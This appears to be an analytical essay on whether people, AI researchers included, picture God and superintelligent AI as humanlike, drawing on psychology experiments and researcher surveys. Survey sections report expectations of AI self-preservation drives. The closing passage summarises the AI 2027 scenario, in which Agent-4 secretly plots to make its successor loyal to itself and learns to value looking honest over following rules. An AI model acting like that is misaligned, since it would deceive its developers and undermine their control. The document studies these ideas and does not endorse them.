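Westh, a scholar of religion at the University of Copenhagen, thinks the wording of the stories led students towards a human God. In the river story, God helps the boy *though* God is answering another prayer far away. "Though" implies that the distant prayer is a reason to doubt that God will help the boy soon, which is true only if distance or divided attention can slow God down. "Before long" adds to the impression by suggesting that God got there quickly considering the circumstances. "Three minutes later" would have been more neutral. A reader who concludes that God dealt with one prayer and then the other has understood what the wording implies. In Westh's view, the students humanized God "because they are competent language users".

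One of the rewritten stories supports him. The student who wrote it began by saying that the story "suggests that God cannot listen to more than one prayer at a time", and compared God to Santa Claus, who visits every house in one night. The student was describing what the story implied, and may not have believed it.

Some of the test statements are open to a similar complaint. In another story, God is helping an angel with a crossword when a woman lost in a forest prays for help. God shows her a path and, in the last sentence, helps the angel finish the puzzle. Barrett and Keil counted it as an error to agree that God finished helping the angel after answering the woman's prayer, but the story gives the two events in that order. In a third story, a woman trapped in a cave prays aloud and God responds by moving a stone. Students who agreed that "God heard the woman's prayer and helped her"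 were marked wrong because the story never mentions hearing. But believers commonly speak of God hearing prayers, and they may mean it as loosely as a programmer who says that a program "wants" a number, in which case some of the apparent intrusions were only shorthand.

Still, the wording did not force these inferences, since readers mostly did not make them when the same stories were about Mog, Beebo and Swek. Westh accepts this, but thinks the printed descriptions were strong cues against making them. On his account, readers weigh all the cues in the text and the situation, and use whichever idea of the agent fits best. The human God is one of several ideas they can use, and stories tend to prompt it. His example is the Babylonian god Girra, who was literally fire in ritual but a person in narrative.

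The two accounts have different implications for AI forecasts. If people fall back on a human model whenever they stop concentrating, it could affect almost any forecast. If stories prompt people to use the model, it is more likely to affect forecasts that begin with a scenario, such as an AI plotting its way out of a locked laboratory, than forecasts that extend a trend in computing costs.

Westh proposed testing how much the wording matters by repeating the task with two versions of each story, the original and one without the cues. He expected fewer intrusions without the cues, but still some, since other features of a story also suggest a human agent. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

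He also disputes the explanation for theological correctness that Barrett gave in 1999. Barrett argued that people hold several versions of the same concept, which may contradict one another, and that the demands of the task determine which one they use. They use a simple, intuitive version when they have to draw inferences quickly, but can manage a more complicated, counterintuitive one when they have time to reflect. Other scholars came to call this "cognitive pressure" and treated it as an established finding.

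But the students in the second and third studies were under no time pressure, and they still added human limits to God. Those who read about God at their own pace scored 0.62, compared with 0.45 for those who had about two seconds per statement. The difference was not statistically reliable, but with only about 15 people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit from extra time. Time pressure may therefore have strengthened the tendency, but it cannot be the main cause. It is also not obvious that stories are more demanding than theology. Westh points out that four-year-olds can retell a story, while abstract discussion comes late and takes training. He agrees with Barrett that people have several, often contradictory, ideas of God, but disagrees about what makes them switch between those ideas.

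### A test without stories

Researchers can also test without stories whether people think of God as humanlike. Barlev (2017), in *How the mind builds evolutionarily new concepts*, describes three experiments he ran with Spencer Mermelstein and Tamsin German. They were partly a response to an objection by the psychologist Andrew Shtulman that resembles Westh's. Shtulman wrote that if people heard stories about a teapot that looks, listens and helps, one could hardly blame them for treating the teapot as a person.

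Barlev and his colleagues used a sentence-verification task, in which people judge single statements true or false while a computer records their answers and, in most conditions, their response times. The statements came in groups of four. "God has beliefs that are true" is correct whether one follows Christian doctrine or thinks of God as a person, because people have some true beliefs. "All beliefs God has are false" is wrong on both views. The two views disagree about the other two statements. "All beliefs God has are true" is correct according to doctrine but would be wrong about any person, and the reverse holds for "God has beliefs that are false." If doctrine had replaced the idea of God as a person in believers' minds, the conflicting statements should be no harder to judge than the others.

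The first experiment tested 39 students who identified as Christians, and they found statements harder to judge when doctrine and intuition conflicted. *Core intuitions about persons co-exist and interfere with acquired Christian beliefs* (Barlev, 2015), an earlier account of the same work, reports that they judged 98.1 per cent of the statements correctly when the two agreed and 89.3 per cent when they conflicted. Students told to answer quickly were also slower on the conflicting statements, averaging 3.22 seconds compared with 2.97. These times cover only correct answers, so the intuitive answer seems to have slowed even students who gave the doctrinal one.

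In the second experiment, with 71 students, accuracy was 93.4 per cent when doctrine and intuition agreed and 81.4 per cent when they conflicted. Conflict reduced accuracy more among students who had only a few seconds to read and judge each statement. Barrett's theory predicts this, so time pressure may matter when people judge single sentences, even if it cannot explain the results with stories. The delay found earlier did not reappear among students without a time limit, who took about as long over the conflicting statements about God as over the rest. It returned in the third experiment, at about three-tenths of a second, but this inconsistency makes it a less dependable finding than the errors.

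The conflicting statements might have been harder only because their grammar was more awkward. To check this, the third experiment replaced "God" with "my priest" in five of the twelve groups of statements. A priest is a person, so doctrine and intuition should not conflict. As expected, accuracy was about the same for the two kinds of statement, at 77 and 74 per cent. In the second experiment, students without a time limit had scored 97 and 89 per cent on the same statements about God. The check is helpful but imperfect, because some statements about a priest were ambiguous (students could not be sure what their own priest knew about the past) and a small difference could have gone unnoticed with 33 students.

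These experiments answer part of Westh's objection. The sentence "All beliefs God has are true" contains no plot, no "though" and no hint that God has limits, yet the idea of a fallible person still interfered. At least some of the human model therefore comes from the reader. *The Embodied God* (Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues, 2019) later reported similar interference from intuitions about people's bodies, according to its full title.

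But the human model led to far fewer wrong answers here than in the stories. Even when doctrine conflicted with intuition, Barlev's students gave the doctrinal answer 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while Barrett and Keil's students gave the wrong answer to about 60 per cent of the statements about God. The comparison is rough, because the tasks were different and Barlev's students were believers, whereas many of Barrett and Keil's were not. Still, it suggests that the stories contributed much of the larger effect in Barrett and Keil's study.

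The results also count against Barrett and Keil's suggestion that some of their students might have had only one real idea of God, which was not the theological one, beneath a respectable theological vocabulary. Barlev's students could apply doctrine in seconds to statements they had not seen before, so they evidently had a working grasp of it, at least for answering questions about doctrine.

An idea can also interfere with someone's thinking without that person relying on it. An English speaker who has learned that the German word *Gift* means "poison" may hesitate over it for years and still understand it correctly every time. Similarly, an AI researcher might be a little slow to agree that a machine could hold a thousand conversations at once, yet include that ability in every forecast. Evidence from lifelong believers and clergy bears on whether long experience removes the interference.

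It is also unclear how people hold the intuition back. Barlev gave students the Stroop test, in which they name the colour a word is printed in and ignore what the word says, such as "red" printed in blue. If suppressing an intuition about God uses the same mental control, people who do well on the Stroop test should show less interference from it. The first two experiments found no such relationship.

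### How well the findings have held up

No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of Barrett and Keil's study. Barrett obtained similar results with Hindus in 1998, according to Westh. Barrett and Keil also mention a study in which Barrett and a colleague used the story method to compare two groups of Christians. The group that worshipped with images of God gave God more human traits.

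The nearest thing to an independent follow-up is Chilcott's *Relations between Gauḍīya Vaiṣṇava Devotional Practices and Implicit and Explicit Anthropomorphic Reasoning*, which used a story-comprehension task with 184 devotees of the Hindu god Krishna in West Bengal. Chilcott predicted that people who took a greater part in practices meant to build a personal relationship with Krishna would humanize him more when they followed a story. The results went against this prediction. They show that the story task does not always produce the results one might expect, but they don't refute Barrett and Keil, who made no claim about devotional practice.

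Hoogeveen and van Elk, in *Advancing the Cognitive Science of Religion through Replication and Open Science*, warn that many findings in the cognitive science of religion are still preliminary and that their reliability has yet to be determined. The Uncomp result, the most relevant to AI, comes from a single experiment with 15 students in the 1990s.

People also varied widely around these averages. *Theories of God* (Shtulman and Rattner, 2018) reports that individual students in the 1996 study judged between 27 and 91 per cent of the God statements correctly, so at least one student hardly humanized God. If AI researchers resemble these students, the gap between what they profess and how they reason will be wide for some and almost absent for others.

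### Limits, not motives

Another difficulty in applying these findings to AI is that the experiments tested only whether students attributed human limits to God. Barrett and Keil's probing statements were about whether God moves, is in a particular place, needs senses, can miss a sound because of a louder one, attends to one thing at a time or does one task at a time. None of them tested whether the students had added ambition, resentment or gratitude to the story, the traits that critics most often accuse AI forecasters of projecting.

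The experiments could hardly have detected such motives, because the stories already gave God human feelings. In them, God enjoys the smell of a chef's cooking, appreciates the chef's disappointment when a sewer line breaks, and is pleased when a girl returns a baby bird to its nest, so a student who remembered God as pleased was remembering correctly. The same is true of Uncomp, whose description included the purpose of doing good, a program for ethics and another for emotions. Nobody has reported what motives students would attribute to a computer described without any.

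Barlev's statements leave this gap open because they, too, are about what God can do and know. They deal more with God's mind than the stories did, including whether God can hold a false belief or know what people want before they pray for it.

People may not treat God's motives and limits alike. Shtulman and Rattner asked 275 students, 42 per cent of whom did not believe in God, which of 12 human properties God has. On average, the students gave God 2.4 of the four mental properties, such as thinking and talking, but only 0.9 of the four physical ones, such as getting wet, and 0.6 of the four biological ones, such as sneezing. Many people therefore profess a God with a somewhat human mind. If they picture God as pleased while following a story, that need not conflict with what they profess. These studies of believers did not test for a gap between what people profess and how they reason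 about God's motives, such as pride.

Psychologists can also check believers' answers against a doctrine. Christians broadly agree that God knows everything, so if someone retelling a story makes God ignorant of something, that is clearly an intrusion. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about superintelligence, and a real system would have limits of some kind. Psychologists could count a limit assumed by an AI researcher as an intrusion only if they already knew that the researcher did not believe the system would have it.

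The human traits that students added to God and Uncomp also made both weaker. Someone who made the same mistakes about a superintelligence would expect it to be in one place, to miss things while it was busy, and to deal with its opponents one at a time. Yudkowsky complains that people underestimate a superintelligence, while Pinker complains that they imagine a tyrant. Barrett and Keil's results fit Yudkowsky's complaint much better.

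## Whether training and expertise remove the intuitive picture

The students who remembered Uncomp moving from place to place had learned about it only minutes earlier. AI researchers think about machines for years, and that much practice might weaken the tendency to picture them as human. Psychologists have looked for this effect in elderly churchgoers, science professors, and people who study or build machines.

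### Decades of churchgoing

Barlev, Mermelstein and German (2018), in *Representational coexistence in the God concept*, gave their true-or-false statements about God to 67 Christians aged 18 to 87. Most were Catholic, and 82 per cent had gone to church at least weekly, on average, throughout their lives. Although they had no time limit, they were 7 percentage points less accurate when doctrine conflicted with intuitions about people than when the two agreed. Their correct answers were also about 0.3 seconds slower.

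Accuracy fell by about the same amount at every age. The delay was longer in the older half of the group (0.47 seconds) than in the younger half (0.15 seconds). Older people were slower in every part of the study, which may have widened this gap. The results therefore don't establish that the human picture gets stronger with age, but they show no sign that it fades.

Age is a rough measure of expertise, since someone can attend Mass for decades without studying theology. Barlev therefore also asked participants how much theology they had studied and how well they knew it. Those who reported more showed no less interference. Three participants had a master's degree in theology and had taught it for decades, one in a church, one in a religious school and one in a youth ministry. All three were slower on the conflicting statements, by between 0.36 and 0.61 seconds. Two were less accurate on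 them, by 4 and 8 points, and the third was 4 points more accurate.

Three people are too few to show much. There were only 24 conflicting statements, so a difference of 4 points is about one answer. Even if none of the three had a real tendency to slow down, all three would be slower by chance one time in eight. Their results are compatible with theological training leaving the intuition in place, but they are weak evidence for it.

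Barlev also asked 50 of the participants whether God is physical the way humans are, and whether God has thoughts and feelings the way humans do. The 23 who said no to both questions lost 9 points of accuracy on the conflicting statements, while the 10 who answered "yes" or "unsure" to both lost 3. The groups are small, but the difference makes sense, because the less human the God people profess, the more they have to reconcile with their intuitions. If the same is true of AI, training that teaches researchers to call superintelligence alien could widen the gap between what they profess and how they reason.

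### Scientists and their childhood intuitions

Scientists can check their theories against observation, which believers cannot do with doctrine, so scientific training might have a better chance of removing an intuition. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested whether it does, using statements such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", which contradicts what children first believe, and "The moon revolves around the Earth", which does not. *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011), an early report of the work, describes results from 65 students. In astronomy, the students judged 83 per cent of the statements correctly when science agreed with intuition and 66 per cent when it did not. Across all ten subject areas, conflict with intuition slowed them by more than 0.4 seconds.

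Some of those errors may come from ignorance. In mechanics the students got only half of the conflicting statements right, no better than chance, which suggests that many had never learned the physics. The delays are better evidence that old and new ideas coexist, since they remained in nine of the ten subjects when the researchers counted only correct answers. Conflict also had a larger effect in subjects that people usually come to understand in their teens or later, such as evolution, than in those they grasp as children, such as fractions. In a larger study that Shtulman and Valcarcel published in 2012, 150 students judged 200 statements, according to Scientific American. Occidental College's *Science fact or fiction* quotes them as concluding that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" a person's first intuitions.

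Professors do better than the public, but not only because of their field. Barlev's dissertation cites a study by Shtulman and Harrington (2016) that used the same kind of statements. Conflict reduced accuracy by 20 points among members of the public, 13 among humanities professors of similar age and 9 among science professors. Humanities professors therefore showed 7 of the 11 points of advantage that science professors had over the public. Expertise in science may account for the other 4.

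The best-known test of professional scientists concerns explanations of nature by purpose. Young children tend to think that rivers exist so that boats can travel on them, and physical scientists reject such explanations. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen, Rottman and Seston tested whether scientists would still reject them in a hurry. *The unscientific thinking that forever lingers in the minds of physics professors* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that 80 physicists, chemists, geographers and other physical scientists judged 100 sentences true or false, including "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Half of them had just over three seconds per sentence, and the others had no time limit.

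The hurried scientists accepted 29 per cent of the purpose-based explanations, and the unhurried scientists accepted 15 per cent. Students and members of the public accepted about half. Hurrying made little difference to how the scientists judged sentences that were false for other reasons, so they had not simply become careless. In a follow-up study, humanities academics also accepted more of the explanations under time pressure. They accepted fewer than students did and no more than the physical scientists, so a career in physics or chemistry reduced acceptance no more than a career in the humanities did.

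Scientists who held religious beliefs, or thought of nature as one big organism, were more likely than most to accept purposes under time pressure, which is easier to explain if at least some of them meant the purposes literally. Still, a scientist could defend some of these answers as shorthand. When biologists say that the heart beats so that blood will circulate, they mean that natural selection favoured hearts because of what they do. A chemist with three seconds may accept the sentence about trees in a similarly loose sense, while one with more time notices that trees do not produce oxygen for the sake of animals.

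### People who study and use machines

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) write in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that both AI experts and laypeople attribute human-like mental abilities to AI. They cite a relevant experiment, but its "experts" were undergraduates, and it did not measure quite what their claim suggests.

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 American students taking a university AI course with 83 online workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots ran on the same program and made identical moves, but each had a different commentary. One gave reasons in words, for instance that it was waiting for a break between the boulders. Another only announced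 its moves ("I will stand still"). The third displayed unlabelled numbers, the program's estimates of how good each available move was.

Participants ranked the robots for intelligence, friendliness and three other qualities. In both groups, the robot that gave reasons generally ranked first. The AI students also judged it the most intelligent, while the online workers had no clear favourite for intelligence, but this difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The students therefore still favoured the robot that talked like a person, despite having taken a course in AI.

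Participants could favour it without attributing a mind to it, however. The rankings allowed no ties, so somebody who thought all three robots were equally mindless still had to put one first. Press reports on an earlier version of the study describe results closer to what Jacovi and colleagues claim. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) reported that the more human-like style led participants to attribute emotional intelligence to the robots. In another report, He (2021) wrote that both groups valued human-likeness but disagreed about what counted as human-like. The revised paper no longer lists this finding.

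The students' training showed most clearly in how they treated the numbers. They found the robot that displayed numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet judged it more intelligent. One student wrote that it "clearly had an algorithm that worked" but admitted having no idea what it would do next. Others thought they could use the numbers to find faults, although the numbers do not show why the program prefers one move to another. All the students had already taken exams on this type of program, but only a few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number. For the rest, the course seems to have added an intuition that anything mathematical is clever, without removing the intuitive picture they already had.

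Using machines for years may even make people more inclined to treat them socially. In a series of experiments that began in the 1990s, people applied social rules to computers, for instance by liking computers that flattered them. When the experimenters asked afterwards, the participants strongly denied that they would ever do this. People may therefore treat a machine differently from how they say they do, although these experiments studied social behavior rather than forecasts.

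A study by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles found that experienced computer users, but not inexperienced ones, tended to believe a computer that flattered them, felt better for the flattery and rated the computer's performance more highly. Johnson and Gardner later noted, in *The media equation and team formation* (2007), that most people expect experienced users to be less prone to responding to computers as they would to people. The suggested reason for the finding is that practice makes a task automatic, and people acting automatically respond to a computer's words as they would to a person's.

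In the 2007 experiment, 60 students worked alone, in a team of people, or in a team that included a computer. Experienced users enjoyed the work more in either kind of team. But when the computer was a teammate, they rated its information lower and moved their own answers away from its suggestions. Johnson and Gardner count this as a social response too, because people can be especially hard on a disappointing member of their own group. A favorable response to the computer would also have counted, so the result is weak support for the claim that experienced users treat computers socially. "Experience" here also means time spent using computers, and long-time users may know little about how they work.

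*Type of Education Affects Individuals' Adoption of Intentional Stance Towards Robots* (Roselli, Navare and colleagues, 2024) found that therapists were more likely than roboticists to explain a robot's behaviour by its intentions. Therapists' work involves inferring what people think and feel, so the difference may come from their training as much as from the roboticists'. By contrast, *The role of prior exposure* (Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues, 2023) found that people attributed more intention to robots after a lecture on how robots work and what they are for. People with a scientific or technical education did so more than those with an artistic one.

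These studies also do not establish what the participants believed. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that people can ascribe beliefs to a robot, in Dennett's sense, without thinking that those beliefs exist. Few experiments on how people deal with robots were designed to test whether people think robots have minds.

### What an expert can use instead

Kelemen, Shtulman and their colleagues conclude that expertise suppresses an intuition without erasing it. If that applies to AI researchers, their picture of a superintelligence as humanlike should return whenever they aren't thinking carefully, perhaps in a quick answer to a journalist. It should cause fewer errors in a forecast that took a month to write, though even the scientists with unlimited time accepted 15 per cent of the purpose-based explanations.

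But an intuition can survive in an expert without affecting the expert's work. Shtulman and Valcarcel mention an experiment in which biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals. This intuition presumably did not affect their research, because biologists studying a plant reason from its cells, its genes and their own measurements, not from a child's idea of what is alive. A detailed alternative model can therefore replace the intuition in an expert's own field, even though the intuition still affects response times.

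None of these experiments can rule that out, because they record snap judgements or impressions, not what experts produce at work. The two accounts imply different advice for a researcher who wants to avoid a human picture of AI. The researcher should slow down and concentrate if expertise only suppresses the picture, but if expertise replaces it, having a good model to use instead matters more than concentration.

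Nobody has a complete model of superintelligence. Botanists built their model of plants by studying them and correcting their mistakes, but no superintelligence exists for forecasters to study. Barlev's dissertation opens with a passage in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that we cannot know what it is like to be a bat, because "our own experience provides the basic material for our imagination". Biologists can still predict what a bat will do by recording its calls and watching it hunt. Researchers can study today's AI systems in the same way, but must then guess how much of what they learn applies to a superintelligence. Expertise in current systems might even lead them to wrongly expect a superintelligence to make the same kinds of mistakes as a chatbot.

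When people rely on imagination alone, they tend to enlarge what they already know. One of Barlev's participants, aged 85, said that God has thoughts and feelings as humans do, "But billions of times more", and added, "I can't imagine what He is like." Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence likewise amounted to speeding up a human mind.

AI researchers do have parts of an alternative model, but these cover a machine's limits better than its motives. Anyone who has worked with software knows that a program can run as many copies at once, so a researcher has reason not to expect a superintelligence to get distracted, as the students expected God and Uncomp to. Knowing about hardware doesn't help researchers predict what the machine would do if it discovered that its makers had lied to it. They can use the argument about goals and means to answer that question only if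 they have already assumed something about the machine's goals. A researcher who has no theory of how training produces those goals will find it easiest to ask what a person would do.

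## What surveys and forecasts by AI researchers show

Most of the professed views quoted so far come from a few well-known writers who say that AI minds could be alien. Thousands of other people do AI research. If they already say that AI will have human traits, they can forecast humanlike AI without contradicting themselves. Several surveys give some idea of what these researchers believe.

### Drives without the argument for them

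*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Of these, 51 per cent agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs, and 37 per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own.

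About 10 per cent of the researchers invited replied, and those who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to do so, so these figures may not represent the whole field. But they show that many researchers openly expect AI to try to preserve itself. If one of these researchers forecasts that an AI will resist being switched off, the forecast is consistent with the view they profess.

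It is less clear why they expect this. The usual argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of the term, but in the detailed results that figure is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. So at least 37 per cent had heard of it, and probably more.

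Of the respondents, 51 per cent expected self-preservation drives, but only 37 per cent knew a little or more about instrumental convergence. At least 14 per cent must therefore have expected such drives while knowing next to nothing about the term. The real figure is probably higher, because some people who know the argument reject it.

Safety researchers, who knew the term best, believed in self-preservation drives only slightly more than the other groups did. On a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement, they averaged 3.71, compared with 3.35 for academics and 3.36 for people in industry. The groups disagreed much more about whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, with safety researchers averaging 1.29 and academics 2.93. The safety researchers' averages are all consistent with only seven people having answered, so small differences mean little. Still, most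 of the respondents' belief in self-preservation drives doesn't seem to come from studying the theory.

Some respondents may have based this view on humans. A respondent who has never read Omohundro may assume that anything intelligent wants to live, because all the intelligent beings they know do. But a respondent can also work out that a machine has to keep running to finish its task, without knowing the philosophical term for this. Others may have reasoned from selection: the programs that are hardest to remove will be the ones that remain, as with bacteria that resist antibiotics. And some may have taken the view from colleagues they respect. In 2023, Hinton and many other prominent scientists had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and a specialist in computer vision could reasonably trust them on a subject outside that specialty.

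The wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. "Drives" may suggest urges to one reader and tendencies to another. "Spontaneously" could lead someone who accepts instrumental convergence to disagree with the statement, because they think self-preservation would follow from whatever goals training had produced. The statement also combines self-preservation with control, and a respondent might expect one but not the other.

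Field suggests that some researchers are sceptical of AI risk because they don't know the arguments. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think of future AIs as tools without goals (29 per cent, against 41 per cent of the others). Those who knew it better also tended to disagree that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. The correlation may also arise because people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about it.

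Some of the written answers sound like Pinker. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another wrote that intelligence and autonomy are "orthogonal" and that current language models have no motivations of their own. Both describe AI as quite unlike a person, so if either made a prediction that depended on AI wanting revenge, it would be stronger evidence of a gap between professed views and reasoning than the same prediction from someone who expects AI to have drives.

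### Desires, emotions and experiences

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked about mental traits directly in a much larger survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they questioned 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 members of the US public. The invitation to researchers described the survey only as being about AI, and 6.2 per cent of those who received it took part. Respondents chose the earliest year in which they thought an AI system would be more likely than not to have each of eight mental capacities. The options were 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never".

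| Mental capacity | Researchers who expect it by 2034 | Researchers who say never | Public who say never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 88% | 1% | 6% |
| Perception and awareness | 84% | 2% | 18% |
| Motivation and action | 70% | 6% | 27% |
| Subjective experience | 59% | 12% | 24% |
| Self-awareness | 45% | 14% | 31% |
| Pleasure or pain | 42% | 21% | 47% |
| Free will | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Emotions | 35% | 26% | 52% |

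Dreksler and colleagues defined "motivation and action" as the ability to have desires and preferences and act on them. Only 6 per cent of researchers thought AI would never have this ability, and 26 per cent thought some AI system probably had it already. About three-quarters expected AI to have emotions eventually, compared with fewer than half of the public. On these questions, researchers said they expected a more humanlike future AI than the public did.

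These answers weaken the comparison with believers who call God unlimited, because most of the researchers do not claim that AI will lack desires or feelings. If one of them predicts that a future AI will be angry, the prediction may be wrong, but it need not conflict with the researcher's stated views. It would contradict the views only of the minority who said that AI will never have emotions.

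However, a mind could have desires unlike a human's. Bostrom's paperclip-maker prefers some futures to others, so it might count as having motivation. Someone could expect such a machine and still call it alien. The question was also about whether any AI system would have each capacity, so a respondent could expect one laboratory to build a machine with emotions and most superintelligent systems to have none.

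The researchers may have meant something different by these words than a philosopher would. When Dreksler and colleagues asked which capacities consciousness requires, only 53 per cent of researchers chose subjective experience, which many philosophers treat as the core of consciousness. So a researcher who expects AI to have "emotions" might mean either feelings or internal states that change how the system behaves.

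Their forecasts also changed with the wording. Those who gave a probability for AI with subjective experience by 2100 had a median answer of 70 per cent. For AI that can experience pain and suffering by the same year, the median was 40 per cent. Some difference is reasonable, because an AI might have experiences without suffering. But the definition of subjective experience had already mentioned pleasure and pain, and Dreksler and colleagues think that emphasizing pain made respondents more sceptical. Professed views about AI are therefore not entirely settled, and comparing a researcher's professed view with a forecast could create an apparent gap just because the wording differs.

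Rao accuses people who fear AI of extending a trend in ability and assuming without argument that subjective experience comes with it. Most researchers in the survey did not make that connection when asked directly. 25 per cent thought that an AI would need subjective experience to develop scientific theories as well as a skilled human, 20 per cent to run a political campaign that well, and 10 per cent to accumulate vast wealth. The highest figure was 43 per cent, for working as a therapist, compared with 68 per cent of the public. These answers count against Rao's accusation as far as professed views go, but Rao thought that people made the connection unconsciously.

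Another result gives Rao more support. Forty-six per cent of researchers surveyed agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, while 25 per cent disagreed. If the danger comes from a machine's abilities and goals, it should not matter whether the machine feels anything. But a person who imagined a being that could suffer and resent its treatment would have a reason to fear it more.

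Respondents may also have agreed because they took subjective experience as a sign that a system was more advanced, or because they expected people to hesitate before switching off a machine that could suffer. The researchers gave this answer openly, so it does not show a gap between how they reason and what they profess. But it suggests that whether a machine has experiences affects how dangerous some researchers think it is, which is part of what Rao would need to show.

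### What nobody has asked

The largest survey of AI researchers is by the group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The survey included new questions about the nature of future AI systems, and most respondents thought that by 2043 some systems would probably find unexpected ways to achieve goals and be able to talk like a human expert on most topics.

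Neither trait is strong evidence of how human the system would be. An AI that talks like an expert could be quite unlike one in other respects, as today's language models often are. Finding unexpected ways to achieve a goal is consistent with both an alien machine and a clever employee.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its results do not seem to have been published. AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent figures in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 survey's results "should be out soon".

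Surveys that mention superintelligence usually ask when it will arrive and whether it will be good for people. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a 2012–2013 survey that asked experts how soon superintelligence would follow human-level machines and what risks they saw. No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers how similar a superintelligence's mind would be to a human's, so nobody knows how many of them say it would be alien, or how many of those still forecast that it will behave like a person.

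### Human yardsticks in forecasts

Many forecasts mention people. Grace and colleagues asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, which they defined as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition compares machines' performance with people's, but a machine could meet it without having a human mind.

AI researchers also forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of machines being able to do all tasks by 2047, but did not give the same chance for all occupations until 2116. One might expect the dates to be similar, since an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. The gap was even larger in 2022, when the dates were 2060 and 2164.

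Respondents who imagined the machine as a very capable person should have expected it to be able to do every job once it could do every task. The 69-year gap between the two forecasts suggests that many did not have this single picture in mind when answering both questions. But the gap does not rule out a human model altogether, because a respondent who thought of a surgeon may have pictured someone who comforts frightened patients and earns the trust of nurses, and found it hard to imagine a machine in that role.

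Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without serious disruption.

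Other changes in wording also had large effects. Some respondents gave the year in which all tasks would have a 50 per cent chance of being automatable, while others gave the probability for fixed years. The combined forecast was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. This change in wording has nothing to do with whether the machine is humanlike, so a shift in forecasts between wordings is not by itself evidence that respondents implicitly model the machine on a human.

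Researchers also forecast how soon AI would far surpass people once machines could do every task better than them. The median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession after two years, and a 60 per cent chance after 30 years.

Yudkowsky might see this as people treating human ability as a natural stopping point, though nothing in the machine makes it one. Two years is not long if machines can already do AI research better than any human. But respondents may have had other reasons to expect a delay, such as the time needed to build computers or the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. They also gave about even odds that automated research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, so they did not assume that progress would stop at the human level.

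### Forecasts that do not need a motive

Expert panels mostly forecast things that can be measured. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys, in which computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth round, which covered when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, what would help or hinder it, and how AI would affect society by 2040.

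Panelists also forecast results on a benchmark from the research group METR, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. This benchmark also measures AI against people, and a forecaster can predict the result by extending a trend. To answer the question about society, however, a forecaster who thinks that AI might deliberately harm people needs some idea of what it would want, though others could answer by thinking about jobs and medicine.

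In another question, the panel considered written scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of rapid progress in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute first reported a 23 per cent chance of that scenario. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that it corrected the wording after criticism, because the average expert had expected 23 per cent of panelists to say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario. The experts were predicting other people's opinions, and a human model is appropriate for that task.

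A survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would progress during 2025 is more directly linked to fears about superintelligence. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Dean and Lifland (2025), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describe the questions as "key markers of AI progress", starting with scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written jointly with that group, explains that the survey helps track an "AI 2027 worldview". On this view, AI takes over AI research and its capabilities surge, creating a range of risks to humanity. RE-Bench scores can test the part about research, but not what a highly capable AI would do.

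The worldview takes its name from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its main AI character, Agent-4, has motives. It becomes better at AI research than any human and secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company that built it. *AI 2027* derives Agent-4's goals from its training. The company rewards success at difficult tasks and often cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, so Agent-4 comes to value success and progress in AI above the rules it was supposed to adopt.

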